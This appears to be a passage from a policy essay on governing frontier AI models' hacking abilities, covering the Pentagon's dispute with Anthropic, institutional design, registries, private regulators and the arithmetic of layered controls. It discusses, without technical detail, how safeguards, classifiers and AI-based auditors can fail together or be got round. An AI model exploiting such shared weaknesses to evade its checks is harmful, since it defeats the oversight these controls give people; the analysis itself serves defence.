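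By March, the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, had drafted a clause that would stop AI systems from refusing requests because of the supplier's discretionary policies. If the agency adopts it, the Pentagon's position would extend beyond the military.

Congress played a small part in the dispute. Hegseth sent several committees the notice that the 2010 law requires, but did not tell them what milder measures he had considered. The main frontier-model bills that followed, FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI, concern how companies test and release models, and none was law by early December. The judges had to work out what Congress had meant in 2010 and 2018, when it was thinking about sabotage.

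Congress could regulate the two disputed uses by statute. It already sets conditions on weapons and intelligence work in its annual defence legislation. It could, for example, require a named officer to approve any AI-proposed attack on a person, or require a warrant before an agency uses AI to combine commercial records about an American. Such rules would bind the Pentagon whichever company supplied the model, and a later president could not cancel them by signing a new contract.

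### Limiting a customer and limiting attackers

The hacking rule also depends on a developer refusing certain uses, but refusing a criminal is very different from refusing the Pentagon. A criminal can open another account but can't order the developer's other customers to leave. The government usually wants to keep criminals out too, and can help the developer identify them. In this dispute the government was the customer, and it had many ways to punish a refusal, including export law, which the Commerce Department used in June to restrict Anthropic's models.

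Vetting would not have settled the dispute either, because it establishes who a user is, and Anthropic already knew its customer was the Pentagon. The two disagreed about what the Pentagon could do on classified networks that Anthropic couldn't see.

A delay also helps less against surveillance than against hacking. Defenders can repair software while attackers wait five months for a hacking model, but making the Pentagon wait five months for a surveillance tool doesn't make Americans any harder to watch, unless Congress uses the time to pass a law.

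Developers can still confuse the two kinds of limit. The CDC ran into refusals in a model built for the general public, and government lawyers later used this against Anthropic. Similarly, if a classifier meant to stop criminal hackers blocked a military security team during an attack, the Pentagon could argue, on the D.C. Circuit's broad reading, that the developer had denied it use of the product.

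A developer that reserves its model's strongest hacking abilities for vetted defenders should therefore agree in advance on which government teams qualify, and test the model with those teams before they depend on it. If Congress turns the hacking rule into a statute, it should specify that refusing an unvetted user does not make a developer a supply-chain risk. Otherwise a company that obeyed the statute could lose its government contracts under a different federal law.

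## Combining the partial controls

Limiting the strongest hacking abilities to vetted defenders requires combining controls from developers, agencies and legislatures, because each control has gaps. Anthropic could restrict Mythos from the day it announced the model, but it had no power to bind Z.ai. The Commerce Department could take Fable 5 offline but could not recall GLM-5.3. Congress could bind every American supplier for years, but it had passed no frontier AI law by early December 2026.

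### Choosing the institution that fails least

The American legal scholar Neil Komesar developed *comparative institutional analysis*, a method for making such choices. For each job, an analyst compares the institutions that could realistically do it and picks the one likely to do it least badly. Komesar's main candidates are markets, the political process and courts. *The Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis* (Cole, 2013) traces the approach to the economist Ronald Coase, who wrote in 1964 that people are "choosing between social arrangements which are all more or less failures".

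The usual mistake is to find a fault in one institution and hand its job to another without examining the second as closely. Richard Epstein, a law professor, wanted courts to compensate landowners much more often when regulation reduces their property's value. Komesar replied that courts have too few judges to hear more than a small fraction of those claims, and that most landowners might do better with the legislature, despite its faults. Cole warns that skipping the comparison leads to a cycle in which market failures prompt government solutions, whose failures then prompt calls for a return to the market. American AI policy has followed a similar cycle since 2023, from Biden's reporting order to its revocation, then from the shutdown of Fable to an accord under which companies police themselves.

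Komesar also observed that institutions tend to "fail together", often for the same reasons. They all do worse as more people are involved and the question becomes more complex. A court can handle a dispute between one landlord and one tenant. But when a technical decision affects millions of people slightly, customers don't read the terms, voters don't follow the bill and few victims sue. General-purpose models have many users and are hard to understand, so a developer's failure is weak evidence that an agency would succeed.

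By this method, the developer is probably the least bad first judge of whether an applicant is a genuine defender, with an agency to hear appeals. A developer can decide in days and watch what the applicant does afterwards, but it earns money from approvals and may turn away a volunteer who has no employer to vouch for him. An agency has no sales target, but an office that handles ten applicants a day would need two years for 5,000. Courts would be even slower. If the developer rejected 500 of the 5,000 and 100 of those appealed, the agency's office could hear every appeal in two weeks.

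### Many authorities or one

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how people govern things without anyone in overall charge. She and her colleagues called a system *polycentric* if it had many formally independent centres of decision-making. In the 1970s, reformers wanted to merge small American police departments into large ones. Ostrom's group compared departments that served similar neighbourhoods and found no case in which a large, centralised department did better across several measures. For crime laboratories and radio communication, however, metropolitan areas with only a few providers were more efficient.

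Testing an AI model's hacking ability is like running a crime laboratory: it needs expensive equipment and scarce staff, and many authorities can use the same result. So even research that favours many authorities supports having only a few testing centres. Monitoring customers is closer to police patrol work, since each developer knows its own users.

*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) applies Ostrom's ideas to AI and argues that overlapping authorities provide resilience through redundancy, while differences among them help the system adapt. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) notes that no central body now has the capacity or authority to coordinate AI governance, and expects networks of public and private bodies to remain the main way of coordinating it. That forecast is reasonable, but a network that nobody designed can easily duplicate reporting requirements while leaving no body with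 the power to stop a model.

Ostrom's best-known cases also differ from hacking in that villagers who share a forest can see the stumps and know their neighbours. In a study of 178 groups of forest users in 12 countries, regular monitoring by the group was associated with better forests, regardless of the group's social ties. An attacker with an open-weight model belongs to no such group. Ostrom's later work on climate policy discusses a closer parallel, *leakage*, in which a factory moves to a country with looser rules and keeps polluting. Leakage is much easier with model weights, which can be moved without relocating a factory.

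### Registries and private regulators

*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes to begin with a national registry of frontier models. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, how much computing and data they had used, what tests they had run and what they knew about a model's abilities and risks, but they would not have to meet any safety standard. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered, much as an employer checks that a new worker is allowed to work. If the government suspended a registration, those customers would have to stop using the model, and their software could check the registry at every request.

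Such a registry would reach foreign developers that want American business customers, which fines often cannot do. It would be most useful against a model that misbehaves on its own and less useful against misuse, because criminals would not check the registry before running a downloaded copy. Hadfield leaves open whether companies should have to check open-weight models they run themselves, partly because such models were then well behind the frontier. Kimi K3.1 Pro is only months behind the frontier, so that question now needs an answer. The registry would also create a weak point, since an official who suspended the wrong model could interrupt thousands of businesses at once.

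Hadfield would also register AI agents, which can act for days with little supervision, so that people they harm can find somebody to sue. Attackers would not register theirs, but a bank could refuse to deal with any agent without a registered owner.

Hadfield's third proposal, developed with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, is a market in regulation. The government would set an outcome, for example that a model must not help terrorists build a biological weapon more than existing tools do. It would then license several private regulators, which would work out the technical requirements and compete for developers as customers. Every developer would have to hire one. A regulator whose methods failed to achieve the outcome could lose its licence.

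The United States already has something similar for stockbrokers. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body, writes rules for its members and can fine or expel them. A government agency supervises it and must approve its rules. The Authority has no competitors, but Hadfield wants private regulators to compete in order to attract money and talent to the unsolved problem of how to test AI. She accepts that developers might capture private regulators, but thinks the risk is probably no higher than with public ones, whose budgets depend on politics.

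With only about five leading laboratories, however, competition between private regulators could work badly. If three regulators shared five customers, losing one could cost a regulator half its income or more. The risk of the government revoking its licence might seem remote by comparison. Officials could ease this pressure by assigning developers to regulators for fixed terms, though that would reduce competition.

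Outcomes are also hard to judge when disasters are rare. A private regulator whose customers had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year would still have a 90% chance of a clean record after ten years. Defenses against hacking are easier to judge, because officials can run simulated attacks every month, but the checks have to be done well. Ostrom cited a study of 93 carbon-reduction projects, which found that the consultants hired to approve them usually lacked the necessary knowledge and spent only a few hours on each. Hadfield acknowledges that the private-regulator model depends on the government's ability to regulate the regulators.

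### Dividing a rule into jobs

Most rules about a model involve six jobs: setting a limit, testing which models exceed it, monitoring how people use them, stopping dangerous uses, punishing violations and fixing what made the harm possible. Whoever writes a rule should list the institutions that could do each job and compare them on reach, speed, knowledge and durability. Which of these matters most depends on the job. Closing an attacker's account requires speed above all, but a limit needs durability, because one that a company can drop in an afternoon offers little protection, however quickly the company set it.

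Each job then needs one lead and one backstop, who takes over if the lead has not acted by a stated time. The backstop should have its own source of information and, if possible, a different boss. For the hacking rule, the assignment could look like this.

| Job | Lead | Tests that decide the choice | Backstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the line | A regulator, under a statute | Reach, durability | The developer's own published limit |
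| Test | CAISI | Knowledge | A licensed private tester with a different test |
| Watch use | The developer | Knowledge, speed | An outside evaluator with access to account records |
| Stop | The developer | Speed | The regulator, by a suspension of up to two weeks |
| Punish | Courts, in cases that federal officials bring | Reach, durability | State attorneys general and victims |
| Repair | The makers of the vulnerable software | Knowledge, reach | The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency |

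The arrangement in this table requires a statute that does not yet exist and much more funding for CAISI than its current $15 million or so. Until both are in place, the developer has to set the limit as well as monitor it, and the private tester is a more realistic choice than CAISI to lead testing.

Critics of layering object that when several bodies share responsibility, each can blame the others. The White House framework of August 2026 had this fault because several agencies took part and no single office was in charge. If each job has one named lead, legislators know whom to question afterwards, though this doesn't guarantee good work.

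The leads and backstops will sometimes disagree, so the author should decide in advance who prevails. For a hosted model, the stricter decision could hold for two weeks, after which the regulator would have to give a written decision that a court could review. Users would lose some days of work to a mistaken pause, as they did with Fable. For a release of weights, the stricter decision should hold until testing is complete, because nobody can reverse the release.

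### The hacking rule at work

Suppose a developer finishes a hosted model on 1 March, and its own test suggests the model's hacking ability exceeds the regulator's threshold. The developer tells CAISI the same day and gives no outsiders access except the testers. CAISI runs its own test and confirms the result by the end of March. Vetted defenders start using the model on 1 April.

The regulator keeps one list of approved defenders, which every developer can use. Hospitals then need only one approval, and developers don't have to make a joint list that antitrust lawyers might question. But an attacker who gets onto the list can apply for every restricted model, so each developer still watches its own accounts.

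On 20 April a security firm reports a way around the model's safeguards. The developer has two days to fix the fault or show that it is minor. If it does neither, the regulator can suspend the affected service while CAISI measures how much the technique adds to what attackers can already do. Officials would have to publish a summary of the evidence, which Commerce did not do in June.

On 19 July, 20 weeks after the first model was ready, a foreign company publishes the weights of a model that is equally good at hacking. By then, the defenders have had almost 16 weeks with the first model. The restriction now does little to stop attackers who can run the substitute, but it still keeps the original from small security teams that never got onto the list. The restriction should end 30 days after CAISI finds a substitute, unless the regulator gives a reason to extend it. A good reason might be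 that the substitute costs fifty times as much to run.

The remaining work is repair, which no institution in the table can complete alone because users have to install the fixes. If defenders found 1,000 flaws in those 16 weeks and users had installed fixes for only 400 by July, 600 known flaws would have remained when attackers got the tool to find them.

### What several layers are worth

Suppose an attacker has to get past three controls: the account check, the classifiers that screen requests, and the target's defences. If, for illustration, each control misses 20% of attempts and the misses are independent, 0.8% get through all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2).

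That figure depends mostly on the controls failing independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) makes the same point about techniques for training safe AI systems. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together only once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time, the same as a single technique, if they always failed together.

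Real controls fall in between. Reliability engineers often estimate what share of a component's failures comes from causes that would also disable its duplicate. Suppose that 5 of the 20 percentage points that each control misses come from one shared cause. In that 5% of attempts, all three controls fail. In the other 95%, each misses about 15.8%, and all three miss together about 0.4% of the time. About 5.4% of attempts therefore get through, nearly seven times the 0.8% that would if the controls failed independently, even though each control still misses 20%.

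Open weights cause a different problem because they let attackers avoid two of the three controls. Suppose the controls are independent again, but 30% of attackers use a downloaded model and meet only the target's own defences. About 6.6% of all attempts then succeed, 6% through open weights (0.3 × 0.2) and about 0.6% through hosted models (0.7 × 0.008).

| Change (illustrative) | Independent controls | 5 points of misses shared | 30% use open weights |
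|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 5.4% | 6.6% |
| Halve the misses of the account check | 0.4% | 5.1% | 6.3% |
| Halve the misses of the target's defences | 0.4% | 5.1% | 3.3% |
| Add an unrelated fourth control that catches half of all attempts | 0.4% | 2.7% | 3.3% |

If the controls share a weakness, adding even a mediocre control without that weakness helps a great deal. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique that fails in different conditions to a more reliable one that fails when the others do. For example, if many attackers use open weights, spending money on the targets' defences helps far more than spending it on vetting.

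The calculation understates the risk because attackers can change their route. If strict vetting raises the share of attempts using open-weight models from 30% to 60%, the share of all attempts that get through rises from 6.6% to about 12.3%. However, the best open-weight models are usually some months behind the best closed models at hacking, which the calculation also leaves out. If the target's defences miss only 10% of attacks by these weaker models, the total with 30% open-weight use falls from 6.6% to about 3.6%.

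People can also weaken the layers by relying on them. If a developer expects hospitals to have good defences, and hospitals expect the developer to have screened out the attackers, each may spend less. If all three controls went from missing 20% of attempts to missing 40%, 6.4% of attempts would get through, eight times as many as in the first example. Officials could test for this with a yearly simulation in which they switch off one control and check whether the backstop detects the failure.

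### Causes that defeat several controls

The most important shared cause of failure at present is reliance on developers' own tests. The state laws, the Illinois audit, the White House accord and CAISI all depend on what developers measure, write or supply. If a developer's hacking test is too easy, a dangerous model could get past all of them.

Testing with AI can make this worse. When the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers write the same program independently, the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a repeat of the experiment with 48 versions written by five AI coding agents using 23 models. These versions also shared many failures. Across many pairs of models, errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and a model acting as a judge favours models similar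 to itself. An auditor who tests Claude's safeguards with another Claude model may therefore miss what the developer missed.

Several controls can also fail together because they answer to the same administration. One president can direct CAISI, the Commerce Department, the NSA and federal prosecutors, and the three main proposals in Congress would put their regulator in the Commerce Department too. A president who wanted to protect a favoured company, or punish another, could weaken several controls with one instruction. State attorneys general, courts and Britain's AISI are outside that chain of command, which is a reason to make them the backstop even when they are slower or know less.

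Several states can also adopt the same flawed threshold. California, New York and Illinois all use 10^26 operations. The uniformity saves developers money, but three laws give no more protection than one against a model just below the line. A national capability test would not share that weakness, but it could miss a kind of attack that the testers had not thought of.

Anyone who stole the model's weights would bypass the account check, the classifiers and the monitoring all at once. The target's defences would then be the only control left, as they are after an open release, but without a public announcement, defenders might not know to hurry.

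Fixing a shared cause of failure usually requires a second test or a second authority, which costs money. Suppose a developer, a private auditor, a federal agency and a state each run a separate assessment, and each assessment costs the developer $500,000. The $2 million total would be a minor expense for Anthropic, but a fifth of annual revenue for a start-up that brings in $10 million. Layering controls can therefore protect large companies from competition, and some will support it for that reason.

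Much of the cost comes from giving every authority the same facts in a different format. Developers could instead file one set of facts for all the authorities and face two independent tests rather than four overlapping ones. Companies whose models score far below the threshold on a cheap first test could skip the rest. Authorities should share the filed facts but judge them independently, because if they all accept one another's conclusions, their controls could again fail for the same reason.

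### Rival designs

Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, favour one national licensing body. Every frontier model would need a licence based on an independent audit against standards set by a neutral technical agency. A submitted audit would count as approved if the government did not object within a fixed time, as with mergers in the United States. National law would override state law on biological weapons and cybersecurity, but leave consumer protection, local data privacy and injury claims to the states. Congress would also bring export controls under the same standards, so officials could not get around the licence with a private letter.

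This design does well on domestic reach and durability, but its weakness is the deadline after which models are approved by default. In the earlier example, an agency with two teams fell 18 models behind each year, and default approval would license those 18 without any government examination. Default approval is safer if it applies only to models that an independent test has placed well below the threshold. A single licensing body can also block everyone by mistake. Beier and MacCarthy are right that without limits on export powers, an administration could ignore the new system whenever it liked.

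An international agency is the only design that might bind Anthropic, Moonshot and Z.ai alike. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, written while the EU AI Act was still a draft, describes one based on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under that agency's bargain, countries share the peaceful benefits of nuclear energy and promise not to build weapons. The essay identifies several barriers to doing the same for AI. Nuclear technology depends on specific materials, and weapons are expensive and hard to hide, while AI is neither well defined nor easy to find. International bodies also tend to exclude companies, which hold most of the power over AI. And governments negotiated the nuclear agency with Hiroshima in recent memory, while AI has had no comparable disaster.

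The attacks of autumn 2026 were nothing like that. An international agency would come much too late to apply the hacking rule to the next several models, and its inspectors could not count copies of a file. China and the United States could instead try a modest agreement to run the same test and pause before releasing weights, which would achieve part of the benefit without a new agency.

Others prefer light national rules. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that members of the incoming Congress want heavy regulation but that any bill must survive a possible veto by a president who prefers a light touch. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. This is a strong practical argument, since a modest law in force protects more people than a strict bill that failed. But light rules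 usually mean disclosure, which would let a developer sell its best hacking model to anyone as long as it disclosed that it was doing so. A narrow statute might do better by leaving most of AI alone and imposing one firm duty concerning the most dangerous hacking abilities.

*State experimentation* is the closest of these designs to Ostrom's, and it can continue under a hostile administration in Washington. It works best when states try different approaches and someone compares the results. Congress can't learn much about thresholds from the three frontier laws because they are too similar, but they will provide some evidence about reporting deadlines and audits. States are poorly placed to vet defenders who work nationwide.

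Private auditors under public supervision can supply the staff that a government cannot hire quickly. They may be the best available choice for testing over the next year or two. But they should not decide how much risk is acceptable, because other people bear that risk and voters can't remove an auditor.

*Liability and insurance* let a government avoid choosing safety methods. If a developer has to pay for the harm its models cause, it has a reason to find the cheapest way to prevent that harm, and an insurer has a reason to check the developer's precautions. Courts assign liability reasonably well when one company's model harms one identifiable victim, but they would do so badly after a hacking wave in which 2,000 firms lost data and nobody knew which model the attackers had used.

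Insurers also rely on losses being independent. An insurer of 1,000 hospitals, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $10 million loss, expects yearly claims of about $100 million and will almost never pay twice that if the losses are unrelated. If one flaw exposes all the hospitals together, the insurer could owe $10 billion. It would probably exclude such events from its policies, as insurers often do with war, and the design would fail in the case that matters most.

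For the hacking rule, the narrow national statute looks like the best frame, because only a statute binds careless American suppliers as well as careful ones. It would leave testing to CAISI and private testers, and use liability for ordinary accidents. A different rule could easily need a different frame. A rule against biased hiring programs, for instance, concerns uses that a state agency can investigate, and it gains much less from a fast national regulator.

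### Signs that an arrangement is failing

Few arrangements collapse suddenly, and the institutions involved have reasons to keep calling a weak one sound. An outsider can look for the following signs of weakness.

- The developer, the auditor and the government all cite the same test result.
- Victims or journalists reveal serious incidents before any developer reports them.
- Testing takes longer than the substitution lag.
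- The number of known but unrepaired flaws grows each month while defenders have early access.
- A developer has approved thousands of defenders and never closed an account, or it rejects many applicants and no appeal ever succeeds.
- Auditors hardly ever fail a client, and developers change auditors after a critical report.
- Officials renew temporary suspensions without publishing new evidence.
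- Two agencies give different answers when a developer asks whom to call about a dangerous model at three in the morning.

A single warning sign may have an innocent explanation. An auditor that reports no failures, for example, might have careful clients. An outsider could check by giving the auditor a model with a known fault and seeing whether the report mentions it.
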